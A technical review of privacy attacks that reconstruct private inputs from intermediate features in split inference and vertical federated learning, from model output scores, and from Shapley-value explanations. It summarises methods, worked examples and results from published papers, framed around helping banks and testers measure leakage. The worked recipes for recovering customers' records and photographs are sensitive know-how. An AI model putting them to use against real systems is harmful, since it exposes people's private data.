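In split inference, a device such as a phone or camera turns a photograph into intermediate features and sends them to a server, which finishes the calculation. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) explains that a small device cannot run a large network quickly, and that the features can take less time to send than the photograph. The photograph also stays on the device, so people often regard split inference as a privacy measure.

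The server's operator receives the features of every photograph, so it can do its job as agreed and still try to reconstruct the photographs later from stored features. Encrypting the connection keeps eavesdroppers out, but the server must decrypt the features to use them, and *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) points out that encryption does not prevent reconstruction once someone has the features.

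In vertical federated learning, the company that holds the labels, such as which past borrowers defaulted, runs the top model and coordinates the other companies. Researchers call it the active party and the others passive parties. During training, the active party compares each prediction with the label and sends the passive parties the gradients they need to adjust their bottom models, which produce the intermediate features. After training, the passive parties still send it intermediate features for each new applicant.

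The active party therefore sees everyone's intermediate features, while the passive parties don't see each other's. So Yang and colleagues treat the active party as the attacker, and they acknowledge that a passive party would find the attack much harder.

### Early attacks, to 2019

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained inverse networks to study what image features preserve. Security researchers later used similar methods as attacks, at first mainly to recover training data. He et al. instead tried to recover the inputs that people give a trained model. These seemed harder to recover because the model's parameters are fixed before the input arrives and so contain no trace of it. However, the device computes the intermediate features from the input, so they retain information about it.

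He and colleagues tested small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. When the server knew the device's layers, it searched for an image with matching features:

x̂ = the x that minimises ‖f₁(x) − H‖² + λ · TV(x)

Here f₁ is the device's part of the network and H is the features it sent. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours smooth images. λ sets the weight given to smoothness. If the device runs more layers, the features contain less information about the image, so the attacker needs a larger λ and the reconstruction depends more on what photographs usually look like.

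A server that did not know the device's layers but could query them trained an inverse network instead. A server that could not query them built a substitute for them and ran the search on that. *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) reports that in these experiments the inverse network did almost as well as the search with full knowledge of the layers. It did better when the attacker trained it on the same data as the original model. Keeping the device's parameters secret was therefore weak protection even in 2019.

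### Four ways to get training pairs

Yang and colleagues' UIFV framework applies inverse models to vertical federated learning. In their example, an assessment agency, the active party, tries to recover a financial technology company's private data. The agency already receives the company's intermediate features, but it needs pairs of records and features to train an inverse model, and how it gets these pairs depends on what else it has.

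Suppose the agency holds records that resemble the company's and can ask the company to run its bottom model on them. The agency then trains its inverse model on each record paired with the features the company returns for it.

If the company will not process the agency's records, the agency can train a substitute for the company's bottom model. It feeds its similar records to the substitute, passes the output to the top model along with the other parties' features, and adjusts the substitute until the predictions match the known labels. Because the top model was trained on the real features, a substitute that leads to accurate predictions is likely to produce similar features. The agency then trains the inverse model on the substitute's features and applies it to the real ones.

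The substitute's features may not match the company's exactly, because different features can lead to the same prediction. Besides similar records, the agency needs their labels and the other parties' features for the same people.

An agency that can send queries but has no similar records can make some up. For a category such as marital status, it picks an option at random. For a number such as age, it guesses a plausible range from the column's name and draws values uniformly from that range. The company runs its bottom model on these records, and the agency trains on the results.

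Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ginver*, found another way to manage without similar data. Their attacker starts with features from real users and does not know the inputs behind them. The inverse model G proposes an input for each set of features, and the attacker submits that proposal to the victim's layers to see whether it produces the same features:

minimise ‖f₁(G(H)) − H‖² + λ · TV(G(H))

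To reduce this error, the attacker needs to know how changing the proposed input affects it, which normally requires the parameters of f₁. Yin and colleagues estimate the effect by making many small random changes to the proposal, querying f₁ on each version and noting which changes reduce the error. This requires queries throughout training, so a query limit could hinder the attack. Once trained, the inverse model needs no further queries and rebuilds an input in under a second. In their tests, earlier methods that searched separately for each image took minutes.

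Finally, an agency without similar records or queries may obtain a few real customer records, perhaps from an employee of the company. If it knows which customers they describe, it can match each record with the features it has already received for that customer and train on the pairs.

### How well the attacks did

Yang and colleagues tested all four attacks on three datasets. Bank has 41,188 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, with 20 input features. Income has 32,561 US census records with 14 features, and Credit has 30,000 records of credit card customers in Taiwan with 23 features. The attacker and the victim each held half the features. They trained the federated model on 80% of the records, and the attacker tried to reconstruct the victim's features for the other 20%.

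The table shows the percentage of input features recovered. A category counts as recovered only if it was exactly right, and a number counts if its error was within a tenth of the scaled range.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Bank | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIFV, "Query Attack" | Similar records and queries | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| UIFV, "Data Passive Attack" | Similar records only | 95.7 | 80.8 | 96.0 |
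| UIFV, "Isolated Query Attack" | Queries only | 66.2 | 94.8 | 44.3 |
| UIFV, "Stealth Attack" | A few leaked records | 90.1 | 72.8 | 93.8 |
| Ginver | Queries only | 78.2 | 80.9 | 69.4 |
| GIA | Similar records only | 55.9 | 18.9 | 41.1 |
| Random guessing | Nothing | 21.0 | 11.1 | 13.9 |

With both similar records and queries, the attacker recovered almost everything. Removing the queries made little difference on Bank and Credit. Removing the similar records weakened the attack more, and Ginver then beat UIFV on two of the three tables. A bank worried about an attacker who can only send queries should therefore test both methods.

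The gradient-based methods did much worse, at 0% to 33%. They had to separate the gradients of 64 records at a time, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they would do on smaller batches.

Yang and colleagues compare their attacks only with random guessing and do not report how often a constant guess would succeed, so it is unclear how much of the 98% on Credit comes from the intermediate features. The scores for categories are easier to interpret because the attacker has to get the category exactly right.

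On Credit, the attack with invented records recovered 75% of categories but only 27% of numbers. An invented marital status looks like a real one, whereas amounts drawn evenly from a guessed range probably look quite unlike real customers' bills. Using the column names still helped. When the attacker filled every column with random numbers instead, overall accuracy fell from 66% to 27% on Bank and from 44% to 14% on Credit.

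A small inverse model was enough for the attacks. With similar records and queries, a single layer recovered 95% of the features on Bank, 92% on Income and 98% on Credit. In the leaked-record attack on Income, one layer outperformed three, 86% to 73%. Yang and colleagues say that larger inverse models generally help, but a large model trained on very few pairs can easily overfit, so a tester should try several sizes.

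The attacks also did not need much data. Accuracy improved as the researchers increased the number of similar records from 0.25% to 25% of the federated training set, or from 60 to 6,000 records for Credit. When they varied the victim's share of the columns from 10% to 90%, accuracy stayed above 60% for every attack except the one with invented records.

On CIFAR-10, each party held half of every photograph. With similar images and queries, the reconstructions had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.85. The substitute model did slightly better, at 0.89, which Yang and colleagues attribute to strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. With invented images, SSIM was 0.58. With eight leaked images it was 0.74, and with 64 it was 0.81.

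### Why a little outside knowledge goes a long way

An attacker with no outside knowledge cannot always reconstruct the input. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning* for a company that runs only the first layer of a network. The company multiplies its input vector x by a table of weights W and sends the agency z = Wx. The agency knows neither W nor x. Rotating x and adjusting W to compensate leaves z unchanged, so infinitely many inputs fit everything the agency sees throughout training.

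It shrinks sharply if the agency knows that some inputs are yes-or-no answers. Suppose the company has two input features: m, which is 1 for married customers and 0 for others, and r, which is income in tens of thousands. Its first layer computes z₁ = 2m + r and z₂ = m + r.

| Customer | m | r | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

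The agency sees only z₁ and z₂. It tries different combinations and finds that z₁ − z₂ is always 0 or 1. Over thousands of customers, that is very unlikely to be an accident, so the agency has probably found a real yes-or-no feature, though it still has to work out what 0 and 1 mean.

If the company has d input features, the agency can search systematically by picking d customers whose features are not combinations of one another's. It tries every pattern of zeros and ones for those customers, solves for the combination that produces each pattern, and checks whether that combination gives only zeros and ones for everyone else. Each extra input feature doubles the number of patterns. Ye and colleagues timed the search for up to 28 features and extrapolated to 30. In their tests on five datasets without protection, their attacks recovered every yes-or-no input feature.

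The method assumes the first layer has at least as many outputs as the company has inputs. With fewer outputs, different customers can have identical features, and the combination that isolates marital status may not exist. The search also takes too long when there are very many inputs.

Leaked records resolve the ambiguity more directly. For a single layer of this kind with ten inputs, ten leaked records with their features are enough to calculate everyone else's inputs exactly, as long as no leaked record is a combination of the others. UIFV's bottom models have three layers and are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why a few leaked records were so useful. The bottom models also produced 100 intermediate features from roughly ten columns of data. A company that sent only three or four numbers per customer would be harder to attack.

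### Output scores

Some federated systems use cryptography to hide the intermediate features and give the active party only the final scores. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, asked how much those scores reveal to an active party that also knows the trained model's parameters. (Two of the authors, Luo and Xiao, later worked on the 2022 attack on Shapley values.)

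Their simplest attack solves equations. In their example, a bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A financial technology company knows the customer's deposit, d, and how often the customer shops online, s. The shared model, a logistic regression with three classes, gives them scores of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049.

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each class and then converts the sums into scores that add up to 1. The difference between the logarithms of two scores equals the difference between the two weighted sums. The bank knows the weights, so it can subtract the parts due to age and income, which leaves:

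0.0003d + 0.01s = 2.434

−0.0002d + 0.03s = −1.511

The solution is d ≈ 8,012 and s ≈ 3.05. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the small errors come from rounding.

A model with c classes gives c − 1 such equations, so the bank can normally recover up to c − 1 unknown features exactly. On a dataset with 11 classes, the attack recovered ten features without error. An approve-or-refuse model gives one equation, which is enough to calculate someone's income if the attacker knows the model and every other input, but not if a second input is also unknown.

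A decision tree returns only a class, but the attacker can use it to narrow down which branches the input could have taken. In another example, the bank uses its own data to narrow five possible paths through the tree to two. The predicted class rules out one of these, and the remaining path shows that the customer's deposit exceeds 5,000, but not the exact amount.

For more complicated models, Luo and colleagues train a generator that takes the bank's own features and some random numbers and proposes values for the missing features. The bank runs the completed record through the federated model and adjusts the generator until the scores match the real ones. Repeating this over many customers lets the generator learn how the two companies' features tend to go together.

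They tested the generator on the Bank data with eight features missing and a logistic regression model. Its average squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.246 for random guesses. Always guessing the middle of the range would have scored about 0.16 or 0.18, depending on which of their two random baselines produced the 0.246. Without the bank's own features as input, the generator's error rose to 0.171, about as bad as guessing the middle. Most of what the attacker learned in this test therefore seems to have depended on what it already knew about the customer.

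An attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters can train an inverse model on scores alone, as in an attack that *PATROL* (2023) describes. The attacker may not need every score. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists a 2019 attack on image classifiers that used only some of the prediction values, along with an additional dataset. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) notes that attackers have the least information when the service returns only the winning label.

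Solving equations can give an exact answer without any similar records, but it requires the model's parameters and few enough unknowns to solve for. An inverse model works without the parameters but depends heavily on the attacker's auxiliary data, as *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) stresses.

In the loan example, the phone retailer has only one score per customer, which would reveal little about 23 unknown inputs. The retailer poses a greater risk if it already knows most of the inputs and can imitate the model, perhaps by downloading the simplified version that the bank published.

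### Sharper images from 2025 onwards

Inverse networks trained on squared error average the possible inputs, so they tend to return blurred images. Newer attacks pass these images to an image generator.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, introduced FIA-Flow, which works in two stages. One network converts the intermediate features into the compressed code that an existing image program uses internally. Decoding that code directly gives a blurry picture, so a second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, first shifts it towards the codes of real photographs. This shift takes one step, whereas older attacks needed thousands of steps per image.

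The attacker needs pairs of images and their features, but not the model's parameters. Ren and colleagues used 4,096 pairs, less than 0.32% of the ImageNet photograph collection. An image classifier identified the correct subject in 37% of reconstructions from a deep layer when the attacker had all 4,096 pairs, and in 28% when the attacker had 128. Random guessing among the classifier's 1,000 categories would be correct about 0.1% of the time.

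In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, published in November 2026, Perera, Merlos and colleagues introduced a method that uses the features more to guide the generator. The method predicts the average code of the images that fit the features and how those codes vary around it. It then draws one code from that range and gradually turns it into a photograph, using the features at every step. A new draw gives a different photograph from the same features.

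Perera and colleagues treat reconstruction partly as a useful service. If a security camera sends only features, its operator might want to see the picture that triggered an alert. But the operator could also see pictures that the camera's owner believed would never leave the device.

They trained on 68,410 images and compared several attacks on five modern networks. On ConvNeXt, one of these networks, FIA-Flow had the smaller pixel error, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 21.9 decibels against 20.8 for the new method. But the new method's images were more useful to other software. A program that outlines objects scored 65.9% on them and 62.7% on FIA-Flow's, so a tester who looked only at PSNR would have picked the less revealing attack.

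### Depth, size and mismatched data

Running more layers on the device usually makes reconstruction harder, but it can take many layers to provide much protection. Ren and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, at four depths. They asked the AI model GPT-4o-mini to describe each original image and its reconstruction, and to judge whether the two descriptions named the same main object.

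| Where the features came from | PSNR (decibels) | Classifier finds the correct subject | Same main object, according to GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Stage 2 | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Stage 3 | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Stage 4 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

Moving the split from stage 1 to stage 3 would give the device much more work but barely reduce the classifier's success. Its success drops sharply only at stage 4, near the end of the network, and a split that late may not save enough computation to be worthwhile.

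Deeper layers can protect an input even when they produce more features than the input has values, because they can discard details that the model does not need and repeat other information many times. Yin and colleagues used colour images made of 3,072 values. The shallowest layer they attacked produced 65,536 features, and the deepest still produced 8,192. Their greyscale faces had 4,096 pixels and 16,384 features at the deepest split. The number of features is therefore only a rough guide, since a layer with fewer features than input values has usually lost information, but one with more may have lost some too.

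The attacker's data need to resemble the victim's to some extent, and how closely depends on the kind of data. FIA-Flow was trained only on ImageNet but also worked on COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. An object detector's results on the reconstructions matched its results on the originals for 69% of objects by a looser standard and 59% by a stricter one. The test shows that an attacker does not need the victim's own photographs, but not that training on everyday photographs would be enough to reconstruct medical scans. Perera and colleagues leave specialised images to future work.

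Reconstruction can suffer more from mismatched attacker data when the inputs are tables, as the attack with invented Credit records showed. An attacker whose similar records come from another country might get marital status right but income badly wrong. The bank should test with data a real rival could hold, and with data from its own customers as a worst case.

These experiments cover tables and images, so they do not show how much of a private message a server could recover from a language model's intermediate features. A company that splits a language model would need separate tests.

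### Telling recovered detail from invented detail

A sharp reconstruction may show a car's number plate with digits that the image generator invented, while a blurred one can make a leak look smaller than it is.

FIA-Flow's two stages illustrate both problems. At ResNet-50's deepest split, the rough and finished images had almost the same PSNR (20.4 and 20.3 decibels), but the classifier identified the correct subject in 4% of the rough images and 37% of the finished ones. The second stage receives only the code behind the rough image, so that code must already have contained some information about the subject, which the generator made visible. FIA-Flow therefore often recovered the subject, but it may have invented details such as the exact fur or brickwork.

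How realistic a reconstructed image looks is a poor guide to how closely it matches the original. In a comparison by Perera and colleagues, the FeatInv attack scored highest on a measure of image quality that doesn't use the original. But on two measures that compare the image with the original, its errors were roughly double those of their own method.

One way to check a reconstruction is to run it through the victim model's layers and compare the resulting features with the released ones. For ConvNeXt, the distance was 0.122 for FIA-Flow's rough images, 0.073 for FeatInv, 0.054 for finished FIA-Flow images and 0.052 for the new method. A large distance means that the reconstruction conflicts with the released features, but a small one does not prove that it is right, because the same car with a different plate might produce nearly identical features.

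Drawing several reconstructions from the same features helps with that problem. If the digits change from one draw to the next, the features probably do not determine them. FIA-Flow returns only one image for each set of features, which hides this uncertainty. Agreement between draws is weaker evidence that the features do determine a detail, since a generator trained mostly on red fire engines may make every fire engine red, whatever the features contain.

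A tester who has the original inputs can change one detail at a time and check whether the reconstruction changes with it. For a camera, the tester could photograph the same car with two different plates and check whether each reconstruction shows the correct one. For a loan model, the tester could submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in age. If the reconstructed ages follow the true ones, the intermediate features reveal age. If both applicants are reconstructed as 41, the inverse model is guessing age from their other details.

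## Rebuilding a record from Shapley values with similar data in hand

An attacker can reconstruct a customer's record from the contributions in a loan report instead of from intermediate features. If the bank's model is linear, the attacker can recover the record exactly with two test applications and some arithmetic. For most other models, the attacker can estimate the record by training an inverse model on similar records.

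### Exact recovery from a linear model

Suppose a model has two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of 2 and −3. The reference sample is (0.5, 0.2). Each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference value. An attacker knows none of these numbers but has a stolen report with contributions of 0.6 and −1.2. The attacker submits two invented applications for comparison.

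| Record | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: (0, 0) | 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.0 | −3 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.6 |
| Invented: (1, 1) | 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0 | −3 × (1 − 0.2) = −2.4 |
| The customer | 0.6 | −1.2 |

Between the two invented applications, raising both features from 0 to 1 raised the first feature's contribution by 2.0 and lowered the second's by 3.0. The customer's first contribution is 1.6 higher than at 0, so the first feature is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8. The customer's second contribution is 1.8 lower than at 0, so the second feature is 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.6. The record is (0.8, 0.6). The attacker has also learned both weights and the reference sample, and can now decode every other customer's report without sending another query.

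*AIモデルの説明可能性Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a Japanese paper by Toma and Kikuchi on inferring inputs from Shapley values, proves a general version of this result. Their attacker estimates each input feature as a constant plus a weighted sum of all n contributions. This gives n + 1 unknowns per feature, which least squares can recover from n + 1 known records if the records are varied enough. For a credit record with 23 features, the attacker needs 24 known applications. The attacker in the example needed only two because it estimated each feature from that feature's contribution alone.

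Toma and Kikuchi confirmed the result on the Adult census data, where a linear attack on a linear model recovered all 14 features every time. The attacker's choice of method mattered, though. In a small artificial dataset with five records to learn from, the linear attack made no errors, while a decision tree trained on the same records was off by 1.00 on average, about one standard deviation of the data.

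Oksuz and colleagues caution that the proof assumes exact Shapley values, while commercial services usually return approximations. But if the service approximates by sampling feature orders at random, even one order gives exact values for a linear model. Switching a feature from its reference value to the customer's value changes the output by the same amount whichever features were switched before it.

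Rounding limits the attack, especially for features with small weights. If the report gives contributions to two decimal places, each can be off by up to 0.005. That error shifts the reconstructed value by at most 0.0025 for a feature with a weight of 2, but by as much as 0.25, a quarter of the feature's range, for one with a weight of 0.02.

The value of a feature with a weight of zero stays hidden, though Toma and Kikuchi do not mention this exception in their proof. Whether it stays hidden also depends on how the service defines Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that some versions give non-zero contributions to features the model never uses. This can happen when a service estimates the absent features from those present, instead of taking them from a reference sample. If a model uses debts but not income, knowing the income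 would change the estimate of the debts, so income would receive a contribution that depends on its value.

Banks often use logistic regression for credit scoring. The model computes a weighted sum of the inputs and then converts it to a probability. It counts as linear here, and the exact attack works, if the Shapley values divide up the weighted sum. But when they divide up the probability, each contribution also depends on the customer's other features.

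### Luo, Jiang and Xiao's first attack

The two-query method goes wrong when features interact. In the earlier example, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂ with a reference of (0, 0), a customer with the record (1, 0.5) has two contributions of 1.25 each. An attacker who drew straight lines through the contributions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would reconstruct the record as (0.83, 0.5). The second value is right, but the first is too low because part of the first contribution comes from the interaction with x₂.

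With more known records, the attacker can instead learn the curve by training an inverse model on those records' contributions. This is the first of two attacks that Luo and colleagues published in 2022; the second needs no similar data. Their inverse model is a small neural network with parameters that start out random. The attacker adjusts them after each batch of known records, over many passes through the collection.

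The network has one hidden layer of 4n neurons and an output layer of n neurons, where n is the number of input features. A sigmoid function keeps every output between 0 and 1, the range to which Luo and colleagues scaled all the features.

As with other inverse models, training reduces the error on the known records, but Luo and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the network from fitting random noise in the contributions. This matters when there are few queries. For 23 features, the network has 4,347 parameters, but 100 known records supply only 2,300 feature values to fit them to. Without some constraint, the network could reproduce those 100 records almost perfectly but reconstruct the victim's poorly.

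The attacker doesn't need to know the reference sample, but the service has to use the same one for the test applications and the stolen report. If the bank in the linear example changed its first reference value from 0.5 to 0.6 before the customer applied, her first contribution would be 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the attacker would reconstruct 0.7 instead of 0.8. Retraining the bank's model would cause similar errors. An attacker with an old report therefore needs test results from about the same time.

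### How much a contribution reveals in theory

Luo and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why the attack should work. They treat feature i's contribution as a function of its value xᵢ plus noise from sampling the orders. They then calculate the mutual information between the two, which measures in bits how much knowing sᵢ reduces uncertainty about xᵢ:

I(xᵢ; sᵢ) = ½ · log₂(Vₛ / Vₑ)

Vₛ is the variance of the feature's released contributions across records, and Vₑ is the variance of the sampling noise. If Vₛ is 16 times Vₑ, the logarithm is 4 and the contribution carries 2 bits. That would be enough to place a customer in one of four equally common income bands. If the variances are equal, the contributions are all noise and carry no information.

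Luo and colleagues conclude that an attacker can always learn something useful from a meaningful explanation, because pure noise would be useless to the customer too. But the attacker can learn very little. If Vₛ is only 10% larger than Vₑ, the contribution carries about 0.07 bits of information.

The formula assumes that both the contributions and the noise follow a bell curve. Luo and colleagues checked this for the contributions with a χ² test, which compares an observed distribution with an expected one. They used Shapley values from Google's platform for two datasets and got p-values of 0.998 and 0.999, so they could not reject that assumption for the contributions.

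These p-values are weak support for a bell curve. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a poor fit, and these are suspiciously high. If the contributions followed a bell curve and the test worked properly, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two results this close to 1 would be very unlikely. The test may have compared densities instead of counts of records, in which case it would rarely detect a bad fit.

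The assumption fails for a yes-or-no feature in a linear model, because the feature's contribution can take only two values. If the feature's variance ratio were 256, the formula would give 4 bits, but a yes-or-no feature carries at most 1 bit.

The formula also accounts only for sampling noise, although in most models a feature's contribution varies with the customer's other features too. Suppose the contributions have a variance of 16 and the sampling noise has a variance of 1, so the formula gives 2 bits. If the other features add a variance of 3 among customers with the same xᵢ, the attacker faces a total variance of 4, and the contribution carries only about 1 bit. Exact Shapley values have no sampling noise, so the formula gives infinite information, even though in the model with an interaction, s₁ = 1.5 fits both a record with x₁ = 1 and one with x₁ = 0.5.

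On the other hand, the formula covers one contribution at a time, while the network takes the whole report as input and can use one feature's contribution to interpret another's. The true leak could therefore be larger or smaller than the formula suggests.

Shapley values are likely to leak some information about a customer's record. With a fixed reference sample, a feature's exact contribution is zero whenever the customer's value equals the reference value, so a contribution well away from zero rules that value out. Experiments are needed to measure how much more an attacker can learn.

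### The withdrawn theorem

Luo and colleagues found an error in the proof of Theorem 1 in their 2022 conference paper. In a 2024 revision, they replaced the theorem with a discussion of what they had observed in their experiments. They say the theorem served mainly to motivate the attack, and that removing it doesn't affect the attack or its results.

The researchers measured the network's errors by comparing its reconstructions with true records, so those errors are the same whether or not the theorem holds. The exact result for linear models is also unaffected because it has its own short proof.

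However, the revision leaves no general guarantee that the attack will work on other kinds of model. A bank with a neural network can't cite a theorem to show that the attack will work or that it will fail, so it will have to test its own model. Anyone relying on the conference version should check whether the argument they need came from Theorem 1.

### The experiments

Luo and colleagues used six real datasets and three synthetic ones.

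| Dataset | Records | Input features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 14 | Whether a person earns over 50,000 a year |
| Bank | 45,211 | 20 | Whether a client will take out a deposit |
| Credit | 30,000 | 23 | Whether a credit card client is a good risk |
| Diabetes | 68,509 | 24 | Whether a patient will return to hospital |
| IDA | 76,000 | 170 | Whether a truck fault involves the air pressure system |
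| Insurance | 90,000 | 85 | Whether a customer has caravan insurance |
| Synthetic (three sets) | 100,000 each | 12 | Which of five groups a record belongs to |

The researchers trained neural networks, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support vector machines. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The support vector machines used curved boundaries to separate the classes.

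The researchers got explanations by deploying their models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and by running IBM's AIX360 on their own computer. Google's service estimated Shapley values by averaging over 50 random feature orders. Microsoft's and IBM's tools used SHAP, which estimates the values by regression. To avoid depending on one reference sample, the researchers repeated each experiment with ten and averaged the results.

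Luo and colleagues trained each model on 60% of the records, gave the attacker 20% and used the last 20% as victims. This is close to the best case for the attacker, because the attacker's records are a random sample from the same population as the victims'. If the attacker were a rival lender, its customers might be older or richer, or might have answered slightly different questions. Luo and colleagues did not test how much such differences would weaken the attack.

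With 100 queries, the reconstructed features were off by about 10% of their range on average. More queries helped only a little. For the neural network trained on Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 queries reduced the error by 0.03. A bank that allows each user 100 free test applications therefore gives an attacker enough queries to achieve most of the attack's accuracy.

Sampling noise made little difference either. In a separate experiment with gradient-boosted trees, Luo and colleagues reduced the sampling error from a fifth of the range of values to zero, and reconstruction improved only slightly. Sampling just 37 random orders was enough to keep the error within a fifth of the range with 90% probability, so a service that saves money by sampling a few dozen orders gains little privacy from the noise.

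Overall, the attack worked best on neural networks, followed by support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Luo and colleagues suggest that tree-based models were harder to attack because a small attack network has difficulty imitating the complicated boundaries of 100 trees, whereas a neural network's output tends to change almost linearly with its important features.

Trees may also discard some of the information. A tree splits records on tests such as whether an applicant is over 30. If no tree in the model has a threshold between 31 and 34, applicants aged 31 and 34 with otherwise identical records will get identical contributions, and no attack can tell them apart. A larger attack network would help with the first problem but would not recover this lost information.

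### Which features leak most

Luo and colleagues also measured the error for each feature separately. They built the synthetic datasets to include features of known importance. Three key features determined a record's group. Some of the others were redundant (weighted sums of the key features), and the rest were random noise. The key and redundant features together made up 25%, 50% or 75% of all features.

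The researchers trained a neural network on each dataset, obtained explanations from Google Cloud and ran the attack. They measured a feature's importance as the average strength of its correlation with the model's outputs, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Share of important features | Correlation with output: important features | Error: important features | Correlation with output: noise features | Error: noise features |
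|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (3 of 12) | 0.32–0.66 | 0.041–0.058 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.118–0.132 |
| 50% (6 of 12) | 0.44–0.69 | 0.038–0.061 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.127–0.133 |
| 75% (9 of 12) | 0.12–0.85 | 0.028–0.066 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.115–0.124 |

In all three datasets, the largest error for an important feature was well below the smallest error for a noise feature. Credit showed a similar pattern among the 12 features reported. Seven had correlations above 0.48 and errors between 0.05 and 0.08. The other five had correlations below 0.1 and errors between 0.11 and 0.28.

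In the Diabetes data, the relationship between a feature's correlation with the output and its reconstruction error was much less clear. The feature most strongly correlated with the output, at 0.60, had an error of 0.124, while another with a correlation of only 0.03 had an error of 0.126. One likely reason is that features vary by different amounts. If nearly every patient has the same value for a feature, an attacker will estimate it accurately whether or not the model uses it. The noise features in the synthetic data are easier to compare because they came from the same kind of random process.

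An attacker can also accurately reconstruct some features that correlate weakly with the output. In the synthetic dataset with nine important features, one feature had a correlation of only 0.12, yet its error of 0.040 was among the lower ones in that set. The attack network may have reconstructed it from the contributions of related features, or the feature may have had a nonlinear effect on the output that the correlation didn't capture. A bank should therefore not assume that a sensitive feature is safe just because the model appears to give it little weight.

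### Comparing the attack with a constant guess

On Adult, with a neural network on Google Cloud, the attack's error was 0.0768. Always guessing the median would give an error of at least 0.097, as calculated earlier, so the attack did better, but it is unclear by how much. The median guess has about 0.7 times the error of random draws (0.1933 here) when a feature follows a bell curve, and 0.75 times when its values are evenly spread. If Adult's features behave roughly like that, the median guess would have an error of about 0.135 to 0.145, and the attack would cut that by a little under half. But in another experiment on the same dataset, type of model and platform, with 1,600 queries and all the contributions released, the attack's error was 0.0905. That would be a cut of about a third, or only 6% if the median guess's error were as low as 0.097.

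The attack's results on the noise features in the synthetic data can also be compared with guesses made without the report. The researchers generated these datasets with scikit-learn, a software library whose usual generator draws noise from a bell curve. When 100,000 such values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, guessing with random draws gives an error of about 0.13, and always guessing the middle gives about 0.09. The attack's errors on noise features were mostly around 0.13. If the researchers used the usual generator and scaling, their network did no better on these features than random draws, and worse than always guessing the middle. The important features have a different distribution, so this calculation doesn't apply to them, but their errors, as low as 0.03 to 0.06, are much more convincing evidence of a leak.

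Categorical features make the average error harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues count 14 input features for Adult, which implies that they represented each categorical feature, such as a person's job, as a single number. If farming is 0.4 and sales is 0.5, confusing the two gives an error of 0.1, the same as an age estimate that is off by a tenth of the range. The published averages don't show how often the attack got categories exactly right. They also don't show how much the Shapley values helped, because the researchers did not run the same attack with only the model's output score.

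### Replications up to late 2026

The review by Oksuz and colleagues, whose search ran to 2 August 2026, lists only two groups that have reconstructed whole records from Shapley values: Luo and colleagues, and Toma and Kikuchi. Toma and Kikuchi repeated Luo and colleagues' attack on the Adult dataset while varying the model and the attacker's training method. They computed the Shapley values themselves from 50 random feature orders, so their work tests the method but not a commercial service.

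They also found that the attack usually beat random draws, except on a random forest attacked with 100 records, where it got fewer features right. They counted a category as right if it matched exactly, and a number if its error was below a threshold. Features strongly correlated with the outcome had small errors. Errors for weakly correlated features varied, and the largest was for hours worked per week, whose correlation was 0.05. This broadly agrees with the results on Credit and the synthetic data.

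The ranking of models was less consistent between the two studies. Tree-based models were the hardest to attack in the earlier study, but Toma and Kikuchi found the lowest average error on gradient-boosted trees when the attacker had 100 records, and on random forests when the attacker had more. A bank therefore can't rely on a tree-based model to protect its customers' data.

The disagreement may be partly due to how Toma and Kikuchi represented categories. They gave every option its own yes-or-no column, which turned Adult's 14 features into 119 columns. A feature with 40 options becomes 40 columns, 39 of which are 0 for any given person. Someone who guessed 0 for all of them would have an average error of only 0.025 without identifying the right option for anyone. Average errors calculated this way can look very good, and are not comparable with those of Luo and colleagues. Toma and Kikuchi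 warn that the conversion distorts their measure of risk.

Toma (當麻) extended the tests to the Bank and Credit datasets and to support vector machines in a longer paper under the same Japanese title. On average, the attack got 65% of features right with 100 known records and 77% with 1,600, whereas Luo and colleagues saw little change in the average error when they added records. The two findings are compatible because slightly improving many estimates can bring their errors below the threshold for counting as right. For a bank, a limit of 100 queries would not stop the attack but could make it less accurate.

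Toma also compared four common procedures for adjusting the attack network's parameters during training. RMSprop and Adam, which adapt the size of each adjustment as training proceeds, did better than the two that do not. A tester who tries only the simplest procedure could overestimate how safe a report is.

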